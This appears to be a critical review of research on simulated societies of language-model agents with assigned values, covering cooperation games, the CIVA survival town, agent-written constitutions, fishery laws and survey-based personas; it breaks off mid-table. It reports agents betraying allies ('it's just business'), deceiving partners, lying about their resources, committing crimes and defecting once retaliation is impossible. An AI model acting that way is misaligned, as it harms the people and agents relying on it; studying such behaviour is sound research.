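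Models' defaults also differ widely when cooperation requires a sacrifice, although Huang and colleagues' ten models made almost identical choices when giving advice. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 standard games from game theory. The models behaved much alike when they had to compete or coordinate, but cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano (August 2025) to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Cooperation also changed between generations from the same developer, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% at OpenAI and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% at Google. The newest Google models cooperated until the other player could no longer punish them, then always defected. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, which suggests that much of the cooperation elsewhere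 depends on the prospect of further rounds. Neither Affonso nor *CoopEval* assigns Schwartz values to the models.

Because of these differences, the same profile can seem to have a large effect on one model and a small one on another. Suppose a prompt to prize benevolence brings cooperation to 80% on both GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6. If their default rates in that game matched Affonso's averages of 1.5% and 71.5%, the profile would have raised cooperation by 78.5 percentage points on GPT-5 Nano and 8.5 on Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher who ran only the benevolent agents would see two equally cooperative societies and might attribute the cooperation in both to the profile. To measure the profile's effect, they would also need to run each model without it, with separate baselines for partners, rivals and strangers who can offer nothing in return.

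## A community that must share resources to survive

For *Human Values Matter* (April 2026), Zhang and colleagues built a simulated community called CIVA, changed the values in its residents' prompts and recorded whether the community survived. CIVA, described in the background section, has 25 GPT-4o residents and three factories, and each resident needs about one unit of resources a day. A resident that misjudges a neighbour can lose everything it owns and disappear from the simulation, whereas Sakamoto and colleagues' agents lost nothing by trusting the wrong partner.

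### What residents can do to one another

Each resident starts with 7 to 9 units, enough for about a week without income. Every day it picks one main action and can add side actions.

| Action | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Main | Joins or stays with a factory, which splits its output equally among its workers |
| Raise | Main | Pays for a new resident to join the town and later receives part of its wages |
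| Explore | Main | Pays one unit to look for other residents, factories and events |
| Idle | Main | Does nothing, but still draws a wage if the resident has a factory |
| Gift | Side | Gives resources to another resident |
| Attack | Side | Tries to seize everything another resident owns |
| Merge | Side | Proposes that the resident's factory absorb another one |

An attack succeeds with probability $\sigma(a - b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the resources of the attacker and the victim, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A resident with 8 units has an 88% chance of success against one with 6, and a 50% chance against one with equal resources. If the attack succeeds, the attacker eliminates the victim and takes its resources. If it fails, neither side loses anything, although the victim may later attack in return.

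Workers similarly decide mergers by pledging resources for or against the proposal, and the side that pledges more is more likely to win. Both sides lose what they pledged, whatever the outcome. If the merger succeeds, one factory takes over all of the other's capacity, and the other closes and releases its workers.

Residents remember only the last three days, each in a summary of up to 50 words. Zhang and colleagues chose three days as the shortest period that lets residents return favours and remember betrayals, though a resident could still forget within a week who attacked it.

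### Why the factories have to merge

A factory with capacity $C$ and $n$ workers produces

$$R = \frac{C}{1 + e^{-0.3(n-6)}}$$

units a day, and each worker gets $R/n$. The three factories have a total capacity of 25, or 8.33 each if they share it equally. With 8 workers, the exponent is −0.6, so the factory runs at 65% of its capacity and produces 5.4 units. Each worker earns 0.67 and needs about 1. A resident that starts with 8 units and loses a third of a unit a day will starve after roughly 24 days.

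After two successful mergers, a single factory has the full capacity of 25. Twenty workers there produce 24.6 units, or 1.23 each, and can save a little.

| Workers | Wage at capacity 8.33 | Wage at capacity 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 2.21 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 2.02 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Zhang and colleagues meant the formula to create a dilemma in which workers must gather in sufficient numbers but avoid overcrowding. But with their parameters, each worker after the first lowers the wage. The community instead needs to merge factories, because three separate factories can support about six residents in total, while one merged factory can support about 25.

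The rules therefore strongly affect which values help. Work takes no effort, so a resident that values achievement can't produce more than an idle one. Residents can hardly express hedonism, because there is nothing to enjoy. They can express benevolence through gifts, power through attacks and mergers, and a liking for change through mergers and new residents. Different values might matter if attackers lost their savings when an attack failed, or if factories were productive enough without merging.

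A similar society shows how much can depend on such conditions. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulated hunter-gatherers using GPT-5-mini (August 2025), with four moral types instead of Schwartz values. Universal agents care about everybody, reciprocal agents about those who care in return, kin-focused agents about their family, and selfish agents about themselves. Each run began with two agents of each type, and children inherited their parents' type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80.

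| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (ample food, types visible) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The most successful morality depended on the setting, though the counts are rough because each setting had only four to eight runs. Kin-focused agents survived most often at baseline and never when food was scarce. Universal agents did best when types were hidden. Zhou and colleagues explain that these agents help everyone, so others can't mistake them for selfish agents.

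### Setting and checking the values

For each of the ten Schwartz values, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write one prompt that stresses the value and one that rejects it. A resident given neither kind of prompt has GPT-4o's default values.

Prompting a resident to reject a value is different from leaving that value out of the prompt. The prompt that rejects power tells the resident to value equality, fairness and mutual respect, which is close to universalism. The one that rejects benevolence tells it to focus on its own advantage, and the one that rejects self-direction lists tradition as a priority. The results for a community "without power" therefore come from residents who were told to value equality.

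All residents also receive an instruction, partly in capitals, to stay in character. This seems inconsistent with the paper's claim to have excluded role-playing directives. The instruction is the same in every condition, so it doesn't favour any value, but it probably makes residents more single-minded.

The researchers checked the prompts with the 57-item PVQ and the 40 Schwartz items of ValueBench, a benchmark of models' value orientations, and averaged three rounds of each. They calculated effectiveness as the change in the target value's rating divided by the scale's range. For example, a prompt stressing power raised GPT-4o's rating for power from 3.19 to 5.97 on the PVQ's 1-to-6 scale, an effectiveness of 2.78/5 = 0.56.

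| GPT-4o's PVQ rating | No value prompt | Value stressed | Value rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.48 | 5.93 | 1.21 |
| Tradition | 3.69 | 5.89 | 1.11 |
| Power | 3.19 | 5.97 | 1.11 |

The prompts push every value almost to the end of the scale. The average effectiveness over all values and both directions was 0.48 on the PVQ and 0.40 on ValueBench. Benevolence is so high by default that a prompt can barely raise it, while a prompt to reject it lowers it across most of the scale, so any comparison between the two directions has to account for the default level. GPT-4o's defaults also differ between the two questionnaires. Its default rating of power is 44% of the way up the scale on the PVQ and 71% on ValueBench.

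A second score, consistency, is the share of related values that moved as Schwartz's circle predicts, with compatible values moving with the target value and opposing values moving against it. The score was between 0.47 and 0.51 for all three models tested. The paper calls this high, but the score would be about 0.5 if each related value had moved up or down at random with equal probability. This near-chance result is surprising because Rozen and colleagues found that value prompts shifted neighbouring values much as the theory predicts. One possible reason is that the score uses raw ratings. If a resident told to reject a value gives low ratings to almost everything, opposing values fall when they should rise. Centring the ratings would have removed that effect.

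Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that prompting can't guarantee that only one value changes, and that its effects are temporary biases. So when a community that rejects benevolence collapses, the cause may be the lack of benevolence or a change the prompt made to some other value.

### Benevolence, tradition and power

The main outcome is the area under the population curve, which is the number of living residents summed over all the days of a run and then rescaled. A long-lived, populous community scores high, but the score doesn't show how a run ended. For example, a community that keeps 15 residents for 50 days and one that keeps 25 for 30 days and then dies out both total 750 resident-days.

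The researchers ran each of the 20 value prompts three times with 25 residents. Three values stood out:

- **Benevolence.** Communities did better when residents prized benevolence and worse when they rejected it. In one log, two benevolent residents exchange gifts to strengthen their bond. In another, a resident that rejects benevolence gives its ally one unit, later thanks it for its help, and then attacks it with the message "Sorry, it's just business."
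- **Tradition.** Stressing it lowered the population, and rejecting it raised the population. Traditional residents were slow to accept outsiders, and one decided against exploring or raising new residents. A resident that rejected tradition wanted to merge factories for the sake of progress.
- **Power.** Stressing it did severe harm, as residents attacked weaker neighbours and formed alliances that they went on to betray. But rejecting power also did harm. Those communities grew little and kept shrinking.

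Zhang and colleagues attribute the last result to egalitarian norms that weakened the incentive to expand, but the wording of a prompt may be a more specific cause. Under the production formula, the community can feed itself only by merging factories, yet the prompt for funding a merger describes it as a "workplace conquest" with an attacker and a defender. A resident that rejects domination has good reason to refuse, even if people starve as a result. If that is why residents refused, calling the same transaction a cooperative might make egalitarian communities thrive. The researchers didn't test other wordings.

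### How many residents hold the value

In the next experiment, each of 15 residents had a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of receiving a given value prompt, and residents who didn't receive it had none. There were again three runs per condition. Zhang and colleagues call this percentage the value's prevalence. They report tipping points near 25% and 75%, where a small increase in prevalence causes a large change in the population. In the appendix, they also describe abrupt changes near 50% for benevolence and tradition, and report that the population score for power approaches zero at around 50%.

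The evidence can't locate a tipping point very precisely. The five levels are 25 points apart, so a sudden change could fall anywhere between two adjacent levels. The actual share also varies by chance. If the program draws each resident's prompt independently, a run with a nominal share of 50% will typically have between 37% and 63%.

One of the jumps is hard to explain as an effect of values. The population score was nearly twice as high when every resident had the benevolence prompt as when 75% did. But the three or four residents without the prompt at 75% were ordinary GPT-4o agents, which already rate benevolence at 5.5 out of 6, so prompting them too should change little. With three runs, luck is a plausible explanation. The merger rule is another, because a single merger can turn a starving community into a comfortable one, and a few more willing contributors might decide whether it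 goes through.

In research on agent populations, "tipping point" also means the share of committed agents needed to convert the rest. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents agree on a name and then added committed agents that always used a different one. Depending on the model (three Llama models or Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and the names, the committed agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to convert everyone else. In experiments with people, the figure was about 25%. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, used small open-weight models such as Qwen2.5-7B and found that the threshold also depends on the size of the population and may vary substantially between runs when the population is small.

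Residents in CIVA don't change each other's values, because each resident's prompt repeats its assigned value every day. A reported threshold near the human 25% is therefore not evidence that CIVA reproduces human tipping points. Fixed values also exclude the effect of social pressure on values, which may matter a great deal in a real community. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) showed in simulations with nine models that pressure to agree with the majority can lead individually aligned agents into a stable misaligned state. If members could influence each other's values, a community in which 75% prize benevolence might end up at 100%, or at 0%.

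### How close the community is to collapse

To study collapse directly, Zhang and colleagues started communities with between 3 and 33 residents and estimated the average daily change in population at each size. An equilibrium is a size at which the expected change is zero. Of the two equilibria, the upper one is stable, so a community that drifts away from it tends to return. The lower one is unstable, and a community that falls below it tends to die out. If the equilibria were at 22 and 3 residents, for instance, a community of 22 could lose almost 19 members and still be expected to recover.

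In these runs, each resident had a 50% chance of receiving the prompt that rejects the value.

| Value that about half the residents reject | Distance between equilibria | Correlation between one day's deviation and the next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The last column gives a second test. A system near a tipping point usually recovers slowly from disturbances, so an unusually small population one day tends to be followed by an unusually small one the next, which raises the correlation between them. The conditions rank in the same order on both measures, but both measures come from the same simulations, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement from a separate experiment would be. Zhang and colleagues present this as an empirical diagnosis and do not claim to have proved that a mathematical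 tipping point exists.

The result for benevolence is large, because a community that could have survived losing 19 members can now survive losing only five. Rejecting tradition makes a much smaller difference of 2.4 residents.

### Which outcome to count

The researchers also calculated four indicators based on theories of how communities withstand shocks. Higher is better for all of them.

1. **Social capital** is a normalised difference between acts of cooperation and betrayal. The formula reduces to the share of cooperation among the two, so 0.9 means nine acts of cooperation for every betrayal.
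2. **Economic development** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the residents' holdings, averaged over the run. Despite its name, it measures equality.
3. **Information and communication** is the share of living residents in the largest group whose members can all reach one another through chains of messages.
4. **Community competence** is output per living resident.

The values rank differently depending on the measure.

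| Change in the residents' values | Improves | Worsens |
|---|---|---|
| More benevolence | Population, cooperation, equality, communication | Output per resident (1.3 to 1.2) |
| More tradition | Cooperation (0.9 to 1.0), equality (0.5 to 0.7) | Population |
| More power | Output per resident | Population, cooperation (0.9 to 0.7), communication (0.95 to 0.80) |
| Rejection of power | Honesty (less deception and betrayal) | Population, distance from collapse |

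The results give an observer who cares most about equality a reason to want more traditional residents, and one who cares most about population size a reason to want fewer. Measures also conflicted in Montes and Sierra's tax society, where norms tuned for equality did badly on fairness, though there the norms varied rather than the residents' values. The paper describes some of the residents' values as "structurally critical", but whether such a value is good or bad for the community depends on the measure used, and the simulation provides no basis for choosing one.

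Some of the conflicts come from the arithmetic of output per resident, which rises when residents die because the survivors share the same factories. In a merged factory, cutting the workforce from 20 to 10 raises the wage from 1.23 to 1.92. Power may therefore raise "competence" simply because more residents die. By the same formula, adding one or two workers is enough to lower the wage from 1.3 to 1.2, so benevolence may lower "competence" simply because more residents survive.

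The equality indicator has a similar flaw because it covers only living residents. Suppose five residents own 1 unit each and five own 9. The Gini coefficient is 0.4, so the indicator is 0.6. If the five poor residents starve, everyone left owns 9 and the indicator rises to 1. This could explain some of the gain under tradition, where the population was also smaller. An observer could avoid this by counting dead residents as owning nothing, or by reporting equality only alongside the number of survivors.

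### The model judge and the seven behaviours

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 (August 2025) to count seven kinds of behaviour in three-day segments of the logs, including cooperation, betrayal, deception and power-seeking. They then correlated the frequency of each behaviour with the value conditions. Stressing power correlated with both betrayal and deception at 0.87, while rejecting power correlated with betrayal at −0.87 and deception at −0.97. Tradition correlated with cooperation at 0.93, and benevolence with sycophancy at 0.79.

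These correlations are the best evidence in the paper that residents acted on their profiles during the simulation. One power-seeking resident invites another to join an attack on a third and then attacks the one it invited, which is clearly deception. But the correlations make the labels look clearer than they are. Power also correlated with cooperation, at 0.67, which the paper describes as counterintuitive. The judge's instructions explain this, since they list alliances and joint attacks as examples of cooperation. Residents who band together to rob their neighbours can therefore raise the community's social capital. The instructions also list mergers under both cooperation and power-seeking, depending on the motive.

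The judge reads each resident's private thoughts to find the motive. A resident told to pursue dominance will write about dominance there whatever it then does, so the judge may partly be detecting the prompt's vocabulary. The researchers checked 30 pieces by hand and found no errors, but a sample of that size is still compatible with errors in up to about one piece in ten. They also warn that the judge and the residents may share biases. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, who developed the verifier trained on human behaviour, raise the same concern about model judges in general. The program records every gift and attack, so comparing these counts for residents with and without the prompt would test the same claim without a judge.

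Zhang and colleagues stress that they changed only the residents' values and that the behaviours emerged autonomously. No prompt orders an attack, but one of the examples in the instructions for writing messages is an invitation to join one, and the instructions also tell residents that the information they pass on may be false. The residents therefore didn't invent treachery unprompted, though their values influenced how often they followed these suggestions.

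### Few runs, a harsh setting and fixed rules

Each condition had only three runs. If a value prompt had no effect, all three of its runs would still end with more residents than all three baseline runs once in 20 times. With 20 value prompts, about one should therefore do so by luck. The findings for benevolence, tradition and power are more reliable, because the researchers picked these three after the first experiment and saw effects in the same directions in new runs.

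Cost doesn't fully explain the small number of runs per condition. All 312 runs used 1.3 billion tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), or about $3,700 at GPT-4o's standard price, which is $12 a run. At that rate, thirty runs of one condition would have cost $360, and the 500 runs that Montes and Sierra used for each norm system would have cost about $6,000.

With Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025), the population trends and the effects of prevalence resembled those with GPT-4o, though the absolute values differed. The researchers warn that the thresholds depend on the model. They also tested only one value, benevolence, in a larger community of 100 residents with a total output of 100, where it again helped and its rejection hurt. Both models are now more than a year old, and Affonso's results suggest that newer ones could differ a good deal in how readily they cooperate by default.

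The paper describes CIVA as a stress test and concedes that scarcity makes cooperative values more necessary than they would be in a rich or well-regulated society. It points out that the pressure is the same in every condition, so differences between them must come from the value prompts. That inference is sound, but the same prompts could have different effects under different pressure, as the hunter-gatherers show.

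CIVA varies the residents' values but keeps the rules fixed, so it doesn't compare norm systems. It can show that a community of power-seekers collapses when attacks go unpunished, but not whether a penalty would have saved it. To test that, a researcher would keep the profiles the same and add a norm, as in experiments that change the rules. For example, any resident whose attack fails could forfeit its savings. The researcher would need to test the norm with more than one value profile, since its effect depends on what the agents already value.

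## Agents that write their own rules

CIVA's rules stayed the same whatever its residents valued. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead asked agents to propose rules. Groups of 4, 10 or 30 agents with Schwartz values spent 25 rounds getting to know one another, and then each agent proposed two rules for a constitution. All the agents ran on Llama-3.1-70B (Meta, July 2024). No group voted on the rules or had to obey them, so the study can show which norms agents with given values propose, but not how well those norms would work. In later studies agents did enact their own rules, which differed a good deal from the ones they had proposed.

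### Building profiles from dilemmas

Most value prompts simply tell the agent what it values. Huang, Zhao and colleagues wanted agents to arrive at their values through experience, as people do, so they built each profile in four steps:

1. They generated 84 ethical dilemmas, such as honesty against loyalty, and a human labeller noted which Schwartz values each one involves.
2. A language model wrote a short narrative that expresses the value.
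3. A second model, acting as judge, removed narratives that were illogical or hard to believe.
4. The agent reflected on its narrative and drew out its own values, in sentences such as "I value authenticity and staying true to myself".

The narrative was written to express a value the researchers had already chosen, although the paper describes the agents as discovering their values. The method is therefore an indirect form of value prompting. It may work better than stating the value in a plain sentence, but the paper doesn't compare the two. The agents also answered a short value survey every five rounds, which could have measured faithfulness and drift. The paper reports none of the answers, so it gives no figures to support its claim that diversity makes values more stable.

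In uniform groups, all agents held values from one higher-order category, such as the one containing security, tradition and conformity. In mixed groups, the agents' values covered the whole circle of values. In both, each agent held either one value or two adjacent ones, such as achievement and power. Agents in control groups had only a name and a minimal backstory. They were an imperfect control because they lacked a longer life story as well as an assigned value. A better comparison would have been agents with a story of similar length about something else, such as a hobby.

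### Who talks to whom

For 25 rounds, agents could invite one another to private conversations and accept or decline. Each agent had five memory slots, and the program merged older memories into summaries.

Agents without assigned values formed loose clusters, and many links ended after one or two conversations. Agents assigned one value each formed tight groups that had little contact with each other. Agents assigned two values each also formed groups, but with more links between the groups. Huang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents with similar values seek each other out, and that overlapping values hold a community together.

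The evidence is mostly a visual comparison of three networks. One of the clusters combines hedonism with conservation, which aren't neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. The links between groups may also result from the experiment's design. If 30 agents hold one value each, spread evenly over ten values, each agent shares its value with two others. If each agent instead holds two adjacent values, with the ten possible pairs equally common, it shares at least one value with eight others. Agents that chose partners only by shared values would then form more links between groups, even if they were no more open to different views.

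In the mixed group of 30, agents discussed decentralised voting and using blockchain to hold AI systems accountable, while the control group mostly made polite small talk. Some agents were therefore designing institutions before anyone asked them for a constitution. An agent's rules might come from these conversations rather than from its own values.

### Rousseau, Locke and Hobbes

Huang, Zhao and colleagues sorted the rules that agents proposed into three types, named after philosophers of the social contract. Rousseauian rules stress consensus and the common good, Lockean rules protect individual rights and fair procedure, and Hobbesian rules secure order through hierarchy. Nearly 90% of the rules from groups without assigned values were Rousseauian. In groups with assigned values, 80.3% were Rousseauian and 15.7% were Lockean. Agents assigned benevolence, universalism or hedonism mostly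 favoured Rousseauian rules, while power and security were more strongly associated with Hobbesian ones.

The paper doesn't explain who or what assigned the labels. It also describes the shares as those of the "highest-rated" ideologies and doesn't make clear whether they cover every proposed rule.

The difference between the groups is small. A group of 30 agents writes 60 rules, so the shares correspond to about 54 Rousseauian rules in the group without values and 48 in the group with them. If each share came from one such group and values made no difference, a gap this large would still arise about one time in eight.

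The Hobbesian result is based on even fewer rules, because only 4% of the rules in groups with values were neither Rousseauian nor Lockean. If the ten values were equally common, agents with power or security wrote a fifth of the rules, so at least four in five of their rules were not Hobbesian, even if they wrote all the Hobbesian ones. They may have written so few partly because they could only talk. Hobbes argued for a strong ruler because he thought people without one live in fear of violence, but no agent in this society could attack or rob another.

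The rules may also merely repeat the profile's wording instead of expressing a value. An agent whose profile mentions everyone's welfare may propose a rule about it simply because those words are in its prompt. Asking each agent for two rules before the first conversation would help test this, since similar answers would mean that the 25 rounds had added little. Repetition doesn't easily explain the hedonist agents' rules about harmony, since a profile about pleasure gives no obvious reason to propose them. The model's defaults are a more likely source of those rules, because the model wrote Rousseauian rules nine times out of ten without any assigned values.

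### Whether diversity helps

The paper's broadest claim is that diversity improves a community's collective behaviour. This claim relies on an "emergence" score that combines conversational depth, rule quality and "safety resilience", but the paper doesn't fully define these parts or how it weights them. Mixed groups scored higher than uniform groups, which scored higher than groups without values. Larger groups also scored higher, as did groups whose agents had two values instead of one. The two-value groups also proposed 20% to 30% more high-quality rules.

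Two of the paper's conclusions go beyond these results. The paper reports a plateau beyond roughly 30 agents, although 30 was the largest group tested. It also warns in its abstract that extreme diversity brings instability, but the most mixed groups scored highest. Larger groups could also score higher simply because they write more rules, since 30 agents write 60 and four agents write eight. If the score rewards variety of ideas, the larger group has an advantage regardless of its members' values.

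Huang, Zhao and colleagues also don't report how different their agents' values actually were. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, propose a measure, using the World Values Survey and agents with assigned nationalities instead of Schwartz values. For two agents with answers $x$ and $y$, it is

$$\text{Div}(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}{\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the largest possible difference on question $k$. If two agents answer two four-point questions and differ by 1 on one and 3 on the other, the result is $\sqrt{10/18}$, or 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. A group's diversity is the average over all pairs.

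Five agents running on Llama-3.1-70B, playing people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, scored 35, compared with 44 for the majority answers of people in those countries. When agents saw each other's answers before responding again, diversity fell in all the systems tested, by 1.3 points on average. A mixed group could therefore become less mixed over 25 rounds of conversation, although nationality prompts may have different effects from value profiles.

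### From proposals to rules in force

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) lists what the rules of an agent society define, including which actions are permitted, how conflicts are settled and what happens after a violation. A list of proposals does not specify most of these things. Several later simulations go further, but they differ in who makes the rules. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a separate legislative module revises the laws after disputes. In *On the Democratic Society of LLM Agents*, agents with assigned personalities propose policies and vote on them as a flood approaches.

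In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI, August 2025) amend their constitution by majority vote every ten turns and then play under it. The agents had no value profiles. In one game, each player receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool and splits it equally. The researchers compared play under the agents' constitutions with play under no constitution and under one that an automated search had found for a multiplier of 1.5. The score combines productivity, survival and harm.

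| Multiplier | No constitution | Written by the agents | Found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The rules the agents wrote helped slightly at every multiplier. The constitution found by search, which tells players to contribute all ten tokens, did best when the pool grew and worst when it shrank, because contributing to a shrinking pool destroys wealth. In a separate trading game, neither set of rules helped.

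In 30 runs across three games, no agent proposed making players pay to punish free-riders, a requirement in the search's constitution. The agents' rules generally depended on voluntary compliance, though one set a 5% penalty for contributing too little. Niranjani and colleagues infer that a self-governing group is reluctant to legislate sanctions against its own members, but that penalty is a sanction, so their examples suggest a narrower conclusion.

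Agents may also enact rules without obeying them. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days. The agents had roles, such as engineer or mediator, but no value profiles. Every town began with the same prohibitions on theft, violence, arson and deception, and could add articles to its constitution by a 70% vote. The town running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (early 2026) added 32 articles and recorded no crimes. The town running on Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) added 12 articles and recorded 683 crimes, according to Fortune (2026).

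The 32 articles did not necessarily cause the peace, since more orderly agents may simply write more laws. In the same town, the researchers confirmed 18 cases of agents lying about their resources, typically by claiming to have no credits when they still had some. Akkil and colleagues published one representative run per town and didn't measure whether agents followed the articles they had added.

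### What passes the vote

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that proposals are a poor guide to a society's norms. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round. They write laws as short computer programs, which a checker tests before a majority vote. The simulation then carries out any law that passes, so agents don't choose whether to comply. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and GPT-5.4 Mini (2026), and ran each five times per condition.

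The fish that remain after a round double, up to the lake's capacity. A full lake of 100 can therefore supply 50 units a round, more than the 35 the agents need. In these conditions, making laws raised the share of communities that finished without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest condition, capacity falls to 56 and the lake can supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. One in 40 communities with laws avoided starvation in that condition, compared with none without laws.

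The agents did propose a drastic remedy, which was to expel members. They rarely passed it:

| Type of law | Share of all proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile, with nobody yet affected in the preview | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Exile was almost absent from these societies' laws, but a researcher who collected only the proposals, as Huang, Zhao and colleagues did, would conclude that it was an important part of their norms. The presentation of a law also affected how agents voted. When Rehm put versions of one exile law to isolated votes, agents voted for it 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Two thirds of the explanations for votes on the deferred version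 mentioned the removal, so agents often understood what they were approving.

In another set of isolated votes, agents faced fatal scarcity and voted on a law that would remove the voter itself. They approved it 34% of the time. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while adding one about self-interest cut it to 2.5%. These sentences resemble prompts for benevolence and self-enhancement, though they aren't Schwartz profiles, so value profiles could affect which rules pass even more than which rules agents propose.

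No published study seems to have given agents Schwartz value profiles and then let them write, enact and live under their own rules. Such a study would have to separate the effect of the rules from that of the agents' values, because a norm's effect depends on what the agents already value. A researcher could have benevolent agents and power-seeking agents each write laws, then test both groups under both sets of laws and compare the four outcomes.

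## Societies built from real survey respondents

In most of the simulations so far, researchers invented the agents' values, often giving each agent a single dominant one. To start with a mix of values like that of a real population, a simulation could instead copy its agents from survey respondents. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, did this with 1,238 respondents to the World Values Survey, then checked whether the agents expressed the copied values in conversation. By the stricter of two criteria, fewer than half did, whichever model they ran on. The agents only discuss policies, such as water limits for farmers or changes to the retirement age. They make no decisions, and their society has no norms.

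### From survey answers to a persona

The survey's seventh wave covered about 90,000 people in 66 countries, with roughly 290 questions per person. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduce ten of these questions to two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, authority and family norms, to secular-rational ones, such as science and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression values, meaning tolerance, trust and creativity.

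Schwartz's ten values describe what individuals pursue, whereas researchers mostly use the two survey dimensions to compare countries. The dimensions also leave out much of what Schwartz measures. They do not clearly capture achievement, power or benevolence, so an ambitious executive and a devoted nurse could have the same scores on both.

Atif and colleagues rated each respondent as high, medium or low on both dimensions. Each agent's prompt contains an invented name, a 100-word biography (age, religion, job and so on), the agent's position on the two dimensions, and a randomly chosen communication style, which combines high or low persuasiveness with high or low receptiveness to other views. The agents ran on GPT-4o (May 2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and Gemma 4 E4B (2026), a small open-weight model from Google.

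The program pairs agents from the same occupational group but different cultures and gives them a claim to discuss. Before each reply, an agent infers its partner's values, decides whether to adapt or defend its position, and considers whether to re-examine its own values. It then replies in up to 30 words. After the conversation, the model summarises what the agent argued, whether its stance changed and how the discussion might affect its values. The program adds this summary to the agent's later prompts. There were 3,895 conversations, about six per agent.

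### Faithfulness and drift

A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), rated each agent on a five-point scale for each dimension, for example from "strongly traditional" to "strongly secular-rational". It rated each agent twice, once for the agent's first two conversations and once for its whole history.

An agent is faithful if its position in the first two conversations matches its profile. For an agent with a traditional profile, the strict criterion requires a position of strongly traditional or leaning traditional, and the lenient criterion also accepts "balanced". An agent has drifted if its position over the whole history differs from its position in the first two conversations.

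| Model | Faithful, strict | Faithful, lenient | Drifted, strict | Drifted, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The lenient criterion raises faithfulness by only three to eight percentage points, so most unfaithful agents leaned towards a side their profile didn't specify rather than sounding neutral.

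Measured drift is low, but the procedure favours that result. Every prompt repeats the assigned profile and tells the agent that values are "deeply ingrained" and change only with time and repeated engagement. The judge rates the first two conversations and the whole history in a single reply, and those two conversations make up about a third of the history. Drift is also measured from what the agent first expressed, so an agent that ignored its profile from the start and never changed would have a drift of zero.

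Atif and colleagues also looked for traits that predict unfaithfulness and found that a persuasive style was the strongest predictor, with odds ratios of 5.04 for GPT-4o, 3.29 for Gemini and 3.26 for Gemma. If 40% of agents with the comparison style were unfaithful, an odds ratio of 5.04 would mean that 77% of persuasive agents were. They suggest that a prompt to persuade makes the model prioritize rhetorical effect over faithfulness to the profile.

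The other styles suggest instead that being unreceptive may matter more than being persuasive. "Persuasive" here means persuasive and unreceptive, and the comparison group seems to be agents high on both traits, because that is the only style without a reported ratio. If so, the two groups differ only in receptiveness. Agents low on both traits were also more often unfaithful on GPT-4o (2.13) and Gemini (2.20). The prompt describes unreceptive people as demanding evidence and logical consistency, which could make even a religious traditionalist sound secular-rational.

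On Gemini, lower-class personas were also more likely to be unfaithful (odds ratio 2.67). This is a problem for a discussion of unemployment benefits, because the simulation is least accurate for the people most affected by the policy.

### The shrinking middle

These errors don't cancel out across the population. The table compares the assigned profiles with the judge's final ratings.

| Share of all agents | Assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
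|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced on both dimensions | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

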